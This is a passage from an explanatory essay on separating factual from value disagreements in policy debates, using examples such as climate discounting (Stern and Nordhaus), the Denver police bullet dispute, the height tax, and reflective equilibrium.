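Factual beliefs can also influence values. An economist who comes to believe that taxes do little harm may start to favour more redistribution, and say so in a survey about values. Friends, teachers or a political party might also shape both a person's values and their forecasts, which could be why the two are so closely related at the ends of Van Gunten's scale.

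Correlations also depend on how much people differ. Suppose every economist believed that a minimum wage of $100 an hour would destroy most jobs, and opposed it for that reason. The forecast would determine their views on the policy but would have no correlation with them, because neither would vary. So the surveys can help explain why economists disagree with one another, but they don't show what matters most to any one economist. This limitation doesn't explain away the minimum wage result, which still counts against Friedman's claim, because the economists' estimates of job losses varied a great deal.

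Fuchs and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a random half of the labour economists answered the parameter questions before the policy questions. Those economists were less supportive of higher benefits for poor families than the ones who gave their policy views first, perhaps because thinking about the effects of benefits made some of them more cautious. But the order of the questions made no detectable difference to the other five proposals, so the result could easily be chance.

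### A million dollars of damage in a hundred years

Sometimes forecasts and values are inputs to a formula, so anyone can change one and see how much the result changes. The best-known case is climate change, where governments must decide how much to spend now to prevent damage later.

Economists compare present costs with future damage by using a discount rate, the percentage by which a sum counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate of 5 percent, $105 next year counts the same as $100 now. A standard rule for setting the rate is:

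discount rate = pure time preference + (aversion to inequality × growth rate)

Pure time preference is the yearly percentage by which people's well-being counts for less just because it comes later. The growth rate is a forecast of how fast people will become richer. Aversion to inequality is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, which is the assumption behind the logarithms used to compare policies A, B and C. If it is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much.

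The economist Nicholas Stern used this rule in a 2006 review for the British government, and another economist, William Nordhaus, criticised his choice of inputs. Their figures were roughly as follows.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Aversion to inequality | 1 | 2 |
| Growth rate | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

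A sea wall that costs $100,000 today and prevents that damage is well worth building at Stern's rate and a terrible waste at Nordhaus's.

Only the growth rate is plainly a forecast, and agreeing on it would not have ended Stern and Nordhaus's disagreement about the sea wall. If Stern had accepted growth of 2 percent, his discount rate would have been 2.1 percent and the damage would have counted as $125,000, still more than 26 times Nordhaus's figure. If Nordhaus had accepted growth of 1.3 percent, his rate would have been 4.1 percent and the damage would have counted as $18,000, about a fourteenth of Stern's figure.

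The other two inputs look like value judgements, though Stern's 0.1 percent is partly a forecast. He thought a person's date of birth should make no difference to how much their well-being counts. The 0.1 percent allows for the chance that some catastrophe wipes out humanity and leaves nobody to benefit from the sea wall.

Greater aversion to inequality makes the future count for less, because people a century from now will probably be richer than people today. Anyone who chose an aversion of 2 on ethical grounds should also want to tax the rich heavily. Diamond and Saez assumed an aversion of 1 when they calculated the value of a top earner's dollar at 3.9 percent. With an aversion of 2, it would be only about 0.15 percent.

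### Whether the inputs are ethical choices or market facts

Nordhaus chose his inputs so that the discount rate would match the return people actually earn on investments, rather than mainly on ethical grounds. If investments return 5.5 percent a year, $4,700 will grow to about $1 million in a century. A government that spent $100,000 on the sea wall could instead have invested the money and left future people about $21 million, which would more than make up for the damage. On this view, Stern's low rate would lead governments to spend more than necessary to help future people.

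Stern and his supporters reply that market returns show how people alive today weigh their own present against their own future. People who will be born in 2080 take no part in those markets. Anyone using market returns must also choose which one to use, because safe government bonds have usually paid much less than shares.

Nordhaus's argument also depends on what happens to the money saved. If the government saves $100,000 by not building the wall and uses it to cut taxes, people may spend most of it, and those who suffer the flood will get very little of the $21 million. Evidence about what governments do with their savings can help settle this part of the dispute. But people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether the present generation may impose a loss on a later one as long as it leaves enough money behind.

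Market returns cannot determine both of the ethical inputs to the discount rate, pure time preference and aversion to inequality. With growth of 2 percent, a discount rate of 5.5 percent fits Nordhaus's values of 1.5 percent for time preference and 2 for inequality aversion, but it fits values of 0.1 percent and 2.7 equally well. Someone could therefore accept the market rate and still agree with Stern that people's well-being matters equally whenever they live.

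Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje asked more than 200 experts about all these inputs for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but the average was 1.1 percent because some experts chose much higher figures. On average, the experts thought ethical considerations should get about 60 percent of the weight in setting the discount rate and market evidence the rest. Most also recommended a different rate from the one the standard rule would give with their own inputs, so they must have relied on something besides the rule.

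The experts recommended discount rates from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent. But when Drupp and his co-authors asked which rates they would find acceptable, more than three-quarters included 2 percent. People who disagree about the inputs can apparently accept the same rate, much as voters with different weights and forecasts can support the same tax.

Small differences in the discount rate still matter over a century. More than nine in ten of the experts could accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent, but the million dollars of damage counts as $370,000 at 1 percent and $52,000 at 3 percent. The $100,000 sea wall would be worth building at the median rate of 2 percent, where the damage counts as $138,000, but not at 3 percent.

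## What clarifying values can settle

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), asked what researchers can do for people whose values they have no authority to choose. He and two colleagues had just taken over a journal whose stated aims were to stay strictly scientific and to criticise social policy. Weber thought that empirical science could not establish what people ought to want, but that their values could still be criticised.

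On his account, a researcher could help Ruth by:

- finding out whether the payment would reduce child poverty. If no available policy would, she has a reason to drop the goal for now.
- forecasting side effects, such as parents working fewer hours.
- showing her what the policy would cost in other things she values. Martin needs the same help, because leaving the tax alone also favours some values over others.
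- working out which basic standard her position depends on, and whether she applies it consistently.

The last kind of help is showing people where their own views conflict. Suppose Martin says that the state may never take one person's earnings to benefit another, but he also supports free schools, which taxpayers without children help to pay for. A researcher can point out that Martin can't hold both views as stated. Martin might turn against free schools, or he might make an exception to his rule for services that benefit everyone in the long run. Either way, he and Ruth will know better what he believes. But the researcher can't tell him which view to give up. In Weber's words, whether people should keep their ultimate standards is a matter of "will and conscience, not empirical knowledge".

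In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Weber told students that a teacher can show them which basic outlooks a political position could follow from and which it could not. By adopting the position, he said, "you serve this god and you offend the other god". He thought the struggle between these outlooks could never end, and he asked who would try to refute the Sermon on the Mount scientifically. Some people believe in turning the other cheek, and others believe that anyone who fails to resist evil shares the blame for it.

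The example is convincing about empirical research, since no experiment could settle whether to turn the other cheek. It doesn't show that other kinds of argument must fail too. In the 1904 essay, Weber himself allowed that philosophical speculation might help determine which values are valid, although he called the judgement "a matter of faith".

Hammersley (2017) says that social scientists now widely reject Weber's proposal that their work should aim to be value neutral, but he thinks the proposal is mostly sound and that its critics have largely misunderstood it. Weber thought that values always guide which questions researchers study, and he wanted researchers to keep their answers separate from their ideals. Critics may have taken him to mean that researchers should have no values at all. Keeping answers and ideals completely separate is hard, as the adviser's decision about how much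 evidence to require showed, but Ruth can still use a forecast of side effects from a researcher who votes the other way.

### Finding the weight at which the choice changes

Suppose a city can spend the same money on either crash barriers that would prevent 20 deaths or a year of preschool for 1,000 children, and everyone accepts both forecasts. The break-even weight is 50 child-years of preschool per death prevented (1,000 ÷ 20). People who value preventing one death more than that should choose the barriers, and those who value it less should choose preschool.

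The table shows what four citizens would choose. The last column gives their choices if a better forecast lowers the estimate of deaths prevented to 10, which raises the break-even weight to 100.

| Child-years worth as much as preventing one death | Choice if barriers prevent 20 deaths | Choice if barriers prevent 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Preschool | Preschool |
| 60 | Barriers | Preschool |
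| 80 | Barriers | Preschool |
| 200 | Barriers | Barriers |

With the original forecast, the citizens with weights of 60 and 200 both want the barriers, so they have no practical reason to argue about their values. The citizens with weights of 30 and 80 disagree about what to do, even though their weights are closer. With the new forecast, the citizens with weights of 30 and 80 both want preschool, and those with weights of 60 and 200 disagree.

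People can use a break-even weight even if, like most, they would struggle to say exactly how many years of preschool are worth as much as a life. Someone who is sure the number is well over 50 can vote for the barriers.

The calculation also shows who needs better evidence. If the barriers might prevent 15 to 25 deaths, the break-even weight is between 40 and 67. Only the citizen with a weight of 60 has a reason to wait for a more precise forecast.

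With a forecast of 80 cents, the break-even weight on the families' dollars is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so Ruth and Martin need only discuss whether the right weight is above or below 1.25.

The city might also divide the money. It would put the first barriers on the most dangerous roads, so suppose that the first half of the money would prevent 14 deaths and the second half only 6. Either half could instead pay for preschool for 500 children. The break-even weight is then about 36 for the first half and 83 for the second. The citizens at 60 and 80 would spend half on each programme, because they think only the first half of the barriers is worth the money. The citizen at 30 would still spend everything on preschool, and the one at 200 would spend everything on barriers.

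So an even split is the best policy under some people's weights but only a compromise under others'. In a 1904 essay, Weber warned against confusing the two. He granted that a politician may have a duty to mediate between opposing views, but denied that the middle course is scientifically truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the most extreme party's ideals.

### The Denver police bullet

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change their handgun ammunition. They said that the standard round-nosed bullet often failed to stop people from shooting back, and their chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which is supposed to flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that this was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet under another name and would cause far worse injuries. The proposed city *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver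 Police* (1974) would have banned it.

*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman intervened in a dispute in which both sides had called on ballistics experts and everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets. As a result, policymakers and ballistics experts were making poor judgments about each other's fields.

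Hammond and Adelman separated the two jobs. They first asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and arrived at three measures:

- stopping effectiveness, the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the chance of serious injury
- the chance of harm to bystanders

The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each measure, and left the question of which measure mattered most to the policymakers.

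The ratings showed that the most effective bullets were not always the most harmful. Stopping effectiveness depended mainly on the width of the entry wound, while the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders depended mainly on how far the bullet penetrated. A bullet that made a wide, shallow wound could therefore protect officers without increasing the danger to everyone else.

The policymakers still could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the three measures equally. The bullet with the best resulting score stopped people more effectively than the one the police were using, and was less likely to injure them seriously and less dangerous to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

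The case is good evidence that separating facts from values can help end a bitter dispute. It is much weaker evidence that people can end one by clarifying their weights, because the policymakers never agreed on any. They didn't need weights to prefer the new bullet to the old one, which was worse on all three measures, just as Ruth and Martin didn't need them to reject policy D. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet in both stopping effectiveness and the risk of harm. The weights therefore mattered only for choosing among those eight.

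Equal weights favoured one side. The ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders rose and fell almost together, so counting them separately gave about two-thirds of the total weight to avoiding harm. A police officer could reasonably have asked to merge them into one measure, which would have raised the weight on stopping effectiveness from a third to a half.

Equal weights also depend on the scale of each measure. Dawes points out, in discussing university admissions, that adding a test score to a grade average makes no sense until both are on a common scale. The usual method is to divide each measure by how much it varies among the options, so adding a few exceptionally dangerous bullets to the list could change how much a given difference in danger counts.

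The city had only one dispute about bullets, so nobody knows whether it would have reached a compromise without Hammond and Adelman. The agreement also doesn't show that the parties chose the best of the eight bullets. And they could agree on a bullet without agreeing on when the police should shoot, which was probably the harder question for some objectors.

Experts can answer some factual questions much more easily than others. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, considers a "science court", in which judges would rule on disputed facts. In his example, an opponent of apple juice claims that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful. This is hard to rebut, because it is intrinsically difficult to show that something has no effect. Denver's experts had the easier task of comparing bullets with one another. If the council had asked them whether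 the hollow-point bullet was "safe", they would have had to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement.

### Trading across issues

Clarifying weights can also help people who would vote differently, because they may differ in how much they care about each issue. Suppose Ruth and Martin sit on a committee deciding whether to raise the top rate of income tax and whether to raise inheritance tax. Ruth wants to raise both, and Martin wants to raise neither.

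Each of them divides 100 points between the two issues to show how much they care about getting their way on each. Martin cares most about people keeping what they have earned, so he gives 80 points to income tax and 20 to inheritance tax. Ruth thinks large inheritances give some children an unfair start, so she gives 70 points to inheritance tax and 30 to income tax. We can assume that meeting halfway on an issue is worth half its points.

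| Decision | Ruth's points | Martin's points |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both taxes | 100 | 0 |
| Raise neither | 0 | 100 |
| Meet halfway on both | 50 | 50 |
| Raise only income tax | 30 | 20 |
| Raise only inheritance tax | 70 | 80 |

If they took the issues one at a time, they might meet halfway on each and get 50 points apiece. They both do better by raising only the inheritance tax. Each yields on the issue that matters less to them, and neither has to think the other is right.

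The gain comes entirely from the difference in their weights. If Martin also gave 70 points to inheritance tax and 30 to income tax, raising only the inheritance tax would give Ruth 70 points and him 30, so he would rather meet halfway. We also can't use the points to judge whether the trade is fair, because we have no reason to think one of Ruth's points is worth the same as one of Martin's. The heirs who would pay the tax also had no say in the trade.

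Bargaining also gives people a reason to lie about their weights. If Martin learns that Ruth cares mainly about inheritance, he can pretend to care about it just as much and demand a cut in income tax in return for giving way on it. Ruth may expect this and hide her priorities, and then they may both miss the trade. A mediator who talks to each of them privately can reduce the problem, though Martin could still lie to the mediator.

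### When the question shapes the answer

So far we have assumed that people have weights and can report them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in 1971, in an experiment with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and the long shot a 33 percent chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many students chose the safer bet but then set a higher selling price on the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Economists would normally expect people to set the higher price on the bet they prefer.

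Slovic found something similar for policies that save lives, in a 1988 study with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath. They described two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million and leave 500 road deaths a year, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. About two-thirds of people asked to choose picked the expensive programme. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and had to fill in the amount that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4 percent gave an answer that favoured the expensive programme.

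The expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, so the break-even value is about $614,000 per life. Most people's answers implied a higher value than that when they chose a programme and a lower one when they supplied a number. A city that wanted to use its citizens' weights could therefore get either result, depending on how it asked. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than simply reporting ones they already had.

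This is a serious problem for anyone who needs an exact weight, but less serious when the choice depends only on a break-even weight. If one question suggests that a citizen's weight is 200 and another suggests 90, both are above the break-even weight of 50, so the citizen should vote for the barriers. If the answers are 90 and 30, the citizen doesn't yet have a settled view, which is useful to know before the vote.

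The city can also ask both questions and show people where their answers conflict. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that people largely stopped reversing their preferences between bets after a trader used the inconsistency to take their money. Citizens get no such feedback on their choices about deaths and preschool places, so they may need someone to point out the conflict.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought it was worth asking people about their values despite their results. In 1993, they and Robin Gregory argued that people who run such surveys should work like architects, helping respondents build a view they can defend, rather than like archaeologists digging up one that was already there. That seems sensible, but it gives up part of the original aim of clarification, which was to make people's weights explicit without changing them. Survey designers who help people build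 a view also influence it, so they should at least publish their questions and let people revise their answers.

### Trades that people refuse to consider

Some people object to the question itself. In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues reported on how people judge a hospital administrator who has to decide whether to save a young boy who needs a liver transplant. In one version, the administrator can either spend a million dollars on the transplant or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo tradeoff because it sets something people regard as sacred, a child's life, against money. In another version, the administrator can save only one of two boys. Tetlock calls this a tragic tradeoff because both sides are sacred.

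People thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide in the tragic case, but worse of one who did so in the taboo case, even if he finally chose to save the boy. They seem to have felt that a decent person wouldn't need to think about the taboo choice. A politician who carefully works out how many years of preschool are worth one life may get a similar reaction, and the dispute may become angrier.

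One reply is that refusing to compare the two does not avoid the choice. The city has enough money for only one programme, and if it builds the barriers, 1,000 children will go without preschool whether or not anyone mentions the number 50. Weber made the same point about inaction. But this reply works only against people who think the city can have both. Others accept that the city must choose but object to setting an exchange rate, perhaps because they fear that officials who get used to setting such rates will start to treat people as replaceable. Whether that happens is partly a factual question that the arithmetic doesn't settle.

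Another reply is that many taboo tradeoffs are really tragic ones. The hospital's "other needs" include nurses and equipment that keep other patients alive, and people who learn this may become willing to think about the choice. But if the hospital would spend the money on a new lobby, calling the choice tragic misleads people, and their first reaction was better informed.

Equal weights may have helped in Denver partly because they let the council avoid this problem. Nobody had to say in public how many serious injuries they would accept in exchange for one officer's safety. A council whose members object only to announcing such figures can use the same method. But if a member thinks it is wrong to trade one person's safety against another's at any exchange rate, equal weights misrepresent that view as badly as unequal ones.

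## How argument can change a value judgement

The economist Lionel Robbins considered Weber's account of facts and values definitive, and he stated its consequences more harshly than Weber had. Robbins (1932) wrote in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that science can often help people who disagree about means. When they disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or of live and let live if the difference matters less. He imagined a committee of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He thought they would probably never agree on whether charging interest is wrong, but might well agree on what happens when a government regulates interest rates, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting".

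Robbins also said that on the morality of interest "there is no room for argument", but here, as in Weber's example of the Sermon on the Mount, other kinds of argument may work where science can't. Lawyers argue about whether a contract was fair without experiments, and judges sometimes change their minds.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam blamed Robbins for persuading a generation of economists to keep ethics out of the study of welfare. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), Putnam complains that people say "that's a value judgement" to stop a discussion, because it is easier than examining what they believe. His reply to Robbins relies partly on a 1967 essay by Sen.

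### Would you still think so if the facts were different?

Sen called a value judgement basic for a person if no change in that person's factual beliefs would lead them to revise it. His example of a judgement that is usually not basic is that a rise in national income improves a country's economic situation. Someone who says this may take it back when asked to suppose that the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer.

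Ruth can try the test on Martin. He says the top tax rate should not go above 40 percent. She asks whether he would still say so if high earners worked just as hard at 45, and he admits he might not. He falls back on a more general judgement, that the government shouldn't discourage work. She asks whether he would still hold that view if surgeons were working until they made dangerous mistakes. Each time he concedes, they find another question that evidence could help to answer.

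Sen pointed out that anyone whose value judgements were all basic could answer every moral question without knowing any facts. Hardly anybody can, so most value judgements are probably open to this kind of argument. A single change of mind shows that a judgement is not basic, but no number of refusals to change it shows that it is, because nobody has considered every possible circumstance. In Sen's words, "no value judgment is demonstrably basic". Robbins therefore could not know that people who disagree about charging interest have reached the point where argument must stop.

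This is a good answer to Robbins's confidence, but it does not show that he was wrong about every dispute. People may have basic value judgements even if nobody can identify them. The test also tends to lead people to very general claims. "The government should do whatever makes people's lives go best" will hold up under almost any change in the facts, because what the government should do under it already depends on the facts. Martin may have an equally general claim about what people have earned, and then he and Ruth disagree about standards again.

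Sen's test covers only changes in factual belief. A person might keep a judgement through any such change and still give it up once someone else points out what it implies.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Robbins also assumed that we can separate factual claims from evaluative ones. Putnam's main counterexample is the word "cruel", which can both describe and criticise. A historian might describe a king as exceptionally cruel to explain why people rebelled. A parent who says that her child's teacher is very cruel is criticising him, and we would be puzzled if she added, without explanation, that he is a very good teacher. Philosophers call such words "thick" ethical concepts, and contrast them with "thin" ones like "good" and "wrong".

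Suppose that whenever a child dies, the benefit office bills the parents for the rest of that month's payment. Ruth calls this cruel. Martin dislikes the whole benefit scheme, but he agrees that the bills are cruel. They have reached a shared value judgement by looking at what the office does.

Putnam argues that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. He is replying to the usual objection, which the British philosopher R. M. Hare seems to have favoured, that "cruel" combines a plain description, such as "causing deep suffering", with an attitude of disapproval. But surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain without being cruel, and someone who debauches a talented young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. To apply the word to new cases, one has to understand what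 the people who use it care about.

Hare gave another answer when discussing the word "rude". A boy punched a classmate for spitting at him, the teacher told him the punch was rude, and the boy cheerfully agreed. Hare concluded that someone can accept the description without condemning the act. Putnam thinks the boy may have meant that rudeness is bad but that his classmate deserved it.

If so, people who agree on a thick word can still disagree about how much it should count. Martin can admit that the bills are cruel but still say that checking for recent deaths would cost more than it is worth. Someone can also reject a thick word altogether. "Unchaste" combines description with condemnation just as "cruel" does, but many people now see nothing wrong with the behaviour and have stopped using the word. Putnam is right that facts and values are often hard to separate, but that doesn't establish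 whether the values built into a word are right.

Putnam also argues that science depends on value judgements. Scientists prefer theories that are simple and coherent, and this preference is a judgement about what people ought to believe. If people couldn't reason about values, they couldn't reason about which theory to accept. This argument works against someone who dismisses all value judgements as mere feelings. It helps less with Ruth and Martin's disagreement about taxes, because scientists who argue about simplicity are all trying to describe the world correctly, and Ruth and Martin may not share such an aim. Putnam accepts that the values used to choose theories and the values in moral disputes reflect different concerns.

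### Two opinions about one gap

The American economist Thomas Schelling used to ask his students whether the tax reduction for having children should be larger for rich families than for poor ones. They thought it clearly shouldn't. He then pointed out that the law could treat a couple with two children as the normal case and make childless couples pay a surcharge, and he asked whether a poor childless couple should pay as large a surcharge as a rich one. The students rejected that too.

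They could not hold both views, because the reduction for having children and the surcharge for being childless are the same sum of money. Suppose a poor couple pays $3,000 in tax without children and $1,000 with two, a difference of $2,000, and a rich couple without children pays $50,000. If the reduction for the rich should be no larger than for the poor, a rich couple with two children must pay at least $48,000, but if the surcharge should be larger for the rich, that couple must pay less than $48,000.

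A student can resolve the inconsistency by giving up either opinion, and the argument doesn't determine which. A student could also insist that the description matters in itself, perhaps because a surcharge insults people who can't have children. That is a reason to word the tax form carefully, but it doesn't help decide how much the rich parents should pay. Many people probably find that they had a view about the words "reduction" and "surcharge" but never had one about the size of the gap.

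Schelling's argument uses only the students' own opinions, so they can't dismiss it as imposing someone else's values. For the same reason, it gives someone whose opinions are already consistent no reason to change them.

### A tax on being tall

A principle can be consistent and still have consequences that its supporters dislike. Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009) confronted economists with such a consequence in *The Optimal Taxation of Height*. The standard theory of taxation aims at the greatest total well-being and assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. It therefore favours moving money from people who can earn a lot to people who can't. But the government can observe only what people do earn, not what they are able to earn, and taxing earnings discourages work.

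Taxing height avoids the problem. Tall people earn more on average, and nobody can become shorter to lower their tax bill, so the government can tax tall people more without weakening their incentive to work.

Mankiw and Weinzierl estimated the height tax from the wages of 1,738 white American men in their thirties. Those over six feet earned 16 percent more per hour than those under five feet ten. In the best tax system for this group, a tall man with an income of $50,000 would pay about $4,500 more than a short man with the same income. Researchers disagree about why tall men earn more. One study attributes the difference to the social effects of being tall as a teenager, and another to good health and nutrition in early childhood, which improve both height and mental ability. The argument holds under either explanation, as long as height predicts earnings.

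Most people laugh at the proposal or recoil from it. Mankiw and Weinzierl say that anyone who reacts this way must reject the theory or at least amend it substantially. This is a problem for Ruth, who judges policies by how well people's lives go. She can't avoid it by giving extra weight to people whose lives go badly, because the argument applies to that standard too.

She could accept the height tax, but she would then find it hard to object to taxing other traits that predict earnings. Mankiw and Weinzierl suggest that good genes might one day be the ideal thing to tax.

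Ruth could keep well-being as her standard and argue that the calculation leaves out some harm. For example, a government that started with height might go on to collect all sorts of personal information. Mankiw and Weinzierl answer that tax offices already take account of marriage, children and disability. A better objection is that tall people would resent the tax. Mankiw and Weinzierl estimate that the gain from the tax is only about 0.19 percent of national income, so it would not take much resentment to cancel it. But Ruth would then have to support the tax in a country where tall people didn't mind paying it. If she would oppose it even there, her objection isn't really about well-being.

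Her remaining choice is to add a principle, for example that people with the same ability to earn should pay the same tax. The economist Louis Kaplow has asked why a society should give up gains for its average member to preserve equal treatment within such a group. Ruth may have an answer, but she can no longer say she cares only about how well people's lives go.

Mankiw and Weinzierl also looked for a height tax that would leave nobody worse off. The best they could find transferred only about four dollars a year per person. They suspect that most people would be comfortable with a larger tax of this kind if one were possible. If they are right, people object less to the government using height than to it making tall people lose for the benefit of short ones. Yet an income tax also makes some people lose for the benefit of others. Ruth could reply that a high earner has more money to give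 up, while a tall man on $50,000 has no more than a short man on $50,000. That distinction is reasonable, but the standard theory doesn't include it.

### Whose money it is before tax

Martin thinks people have a right to keep what they have earned, and he measures this by the pre-tax income on his payslip. In *The Myth of Ownership*, Murphy and Nagel (2002) argue that this wrongly treats pre-tax income as what people would have if the government took nothing. Without taxes there would be no courts to enforce contracts and no police to stop theft, and hardly anyone could earn a surgeon's salary. Pre-tax income exists only within a system of laws that taxes pay for, and those laws, including the tax laws, determine who owns what. They conclude that pre-tax income has "no independent moral significance". On their view, Ruth and Martin should be asking whether the whole system of property, taxes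 and spending is just.

Libertarians find this outrageous. The Future of Freedom Foundation's review of the book, also titled *The Myth of Ownership*, gives the example of a carpenter who gets $150 for repairing a rotten patch on a house. He naturally thinks he owns the $150 and that the government later takes some of it. A libertarian can add that the carpenter and the householder agreed on the price themselves. On this view, courts protect a claim the carpenter already has, just as the police protect his life without having given it to him. The government may charge him for the protection, but that doesn't entitle it to spend his money on other people's children.

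*On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income*, a short essay on the book, tries to reach Murphy and Nagel's conclusion without denying that property is a natural right. It argues that even if people have a right to the fruits of their labour, nobody can say what those fruits are without relying on legal and social norms about fair bargaining and prices. A surgeon's pay, for example, depends on how many people the law allows to practise surgery. If twice as many could practise, she might earn far less for the same operations, and it is hard to say which salary she has a natural right to. This version seems harder for Martin to answer, because it works even if he is right about natural rights.

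He can accept all of this and still oppose the tax. The claim that the law makes high salaries possible is descriptive, and he can reply that the law ought to let people keep most of what others freely agree to pay them. Murphy and Nagel leave room for this argument. But he now has to give a reason other than the payslip for preferring such laws.

Ruth may also have to give up some of her views. If she complains that the rich pay too small a percentage of their income, she too is measuring from pre-tax income. Murphy (2005), in *Book symposium*, says that traditional ideas of fairness in taxation are misguided for this reason, including the idea that people with equal incomes should pay equal tax. Ruth may have been relying on something like that idea to resist the height tax.

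### Explaining where an intuition comes from

People sometimes abandon an intuition when they learn what produced it. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for preferences that come only from familiarity. Suppose Martin thinks that raising the top tax rate from 40 to 45 percent would be a mistake. Ruth asks about cutting it to 35, and he thinks that would be a mistake too. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the current rate were exactly the best one, and a liking for what he is used to would explain both answers.

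Martin may have a better explanation. People have bought houses and chosen careers expecting a rate of 40 percent, so any change does some harm. If that is his reason, he should want a country that already has a 45 percent rate to keep it. If he would rather that country cut its rate, the harm of changing isn't his reason.

Martin's feeling that income tax takes what is his may have a similar weakness. Many governments also tax employers on the wages they pay, and that tax often does not appear on the payslip. Economists generally think that workers bear much of it through lower wages. If Martin resents the income tax but never thinks about the employer tax, his feeling may depend more on what his payslip shows than on what he has earned.

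The listener can dispute the explanation, or accept it and deny that it matters. If Ruth supports the child benefit because she grew up poor, her childhood may have biased her, or it may have taught her what poverty is like. To discredit her view, Martin would have to show that she would hold it whether or not it was right. Each side can also explain away the other's intuitions, and if everyone does this, nobody has anything left to reason from. For example, an economist may say that people recoil from the height tax because it is unfamiliar, and those people may answer that only someone with years of training in the standard theory could find it acceptable.

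Some values also disappear without anyone having argued against them. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, distinguish cases where people reject an old value from cases where they still hold it but can no longer get what they value. The second can lead to the first, since people often stop wanting what they can't have. If Martin stopped caring about high taxes because every party had promised them, that would not be evidence that Ruth had been right. Nussbaum and Sen think a rejection deserves respect when it rests on reasoned criticism from within, drawing on new facts or a new understanding of old ones.

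### Adjusting principles and judgements until they fit

Each of these arguments reveals a conflict between things the listener believes and leaves the listener to decide what to give up. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a systematic way to resolve such conflicts. We start with the judgements about particular cases that we are most confident in and look for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we are less sure of. Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the state in which our principles and judgements fit together.

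Ruth might begin with the principle that taxes should make people's lives go as well as possible overall, and then decide that she can't accept the height tax. So she adds that nobody should pay more tax because of a trait they can't change. But this rules out tax relief for disabled people, which she supports, because everyone else pays more for not being disabled. She then tries allowing relief for traits that put people at a disadvantage, but these include being short if short people earn less, and Mankiw and Weinzierl themselves compare the height tax to disability insurance. Finally, she limits relief to serious disadvantages. She has kept most of what she started with, but she now holds a principle she hadn't thought of before and still has to say what counts as serious.

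A person could reach this state just by making their existing opinions consistent. Rawls wanted people to also consider rival theories and the best arguments for them, and philosophers call the result wide reflective equilibrium. To reach it, Martin would have to take Murphy and Nagel's arguments seriously.

The main objection is that people who start with different convictions may reach different conclusions. Martin is more confident that people own what they earn than he is in any principle about well-being. When he meets Murphy and Nagel's argument, he will revise his account of ownership and keep the conclusion that the tax is wrong. Ruth will do the reverse. Each may end up with perfectly consistent views. Richard Brandt complained that the method might only rearrange people's prejudices.

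Defenders point out that scientists also start with different beliefs and adjust their theories to fit. But scientists have observations that can surprise everyone at once, and it isn't obvious what would play that role for value judgements. Defenders can also say, correctly, that a person may give up any starting point along the way. This means we can't predict that Ruth and Martin will go on disagreeing, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect them to agree. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium, and some philosophers think that in certain disputes, which they call deep disagreements, people share too little common ground for argument to work at all.

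### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Ruth and Martin would have a better chance of agreeing if they could start from a premise that neither could reasonably reject. Impartiality looks promising, since neither would say that a tax is fair just because someone else pays it. The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both turned this idea into a thought experiment in which a person chooses how to arrange a society without knowing what their place in it will be. But Harsanyi concluded that the person would choose the highest average well-being, while Rawls concluded that they would give priority to the worst off.

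Harsanyi set out his version in the 1950s. He assumed that someone who might turn out to be anybody should assign an equal chance to being each person. He also assumed that a rational person facing a risk multiplies the value of each outcome, or its utility, by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. In a society of three people, each outcome has a probability of one third, so the value of a policy is

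(utility of the poor person + utility of the middle person + utility of the rich person) ÷ 3

This is the average utility. Self-interest and ignorance together lead the chooser to the utilitarian standard, even if the chooser doesn't care about anyone else.

Rawls thought that a person behind his veil of ignorance would have no basis for assigning probabilities, not even equal ones. They would be choosing for life, and some arrangements might leave them enslaved or destitute. If they could secure a decent minimum, he argued, they would care little about getting more. He thought it rational in these conditions to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. He also thought that people should agree only to terms they could honestly keep if they ended up at the bottom.

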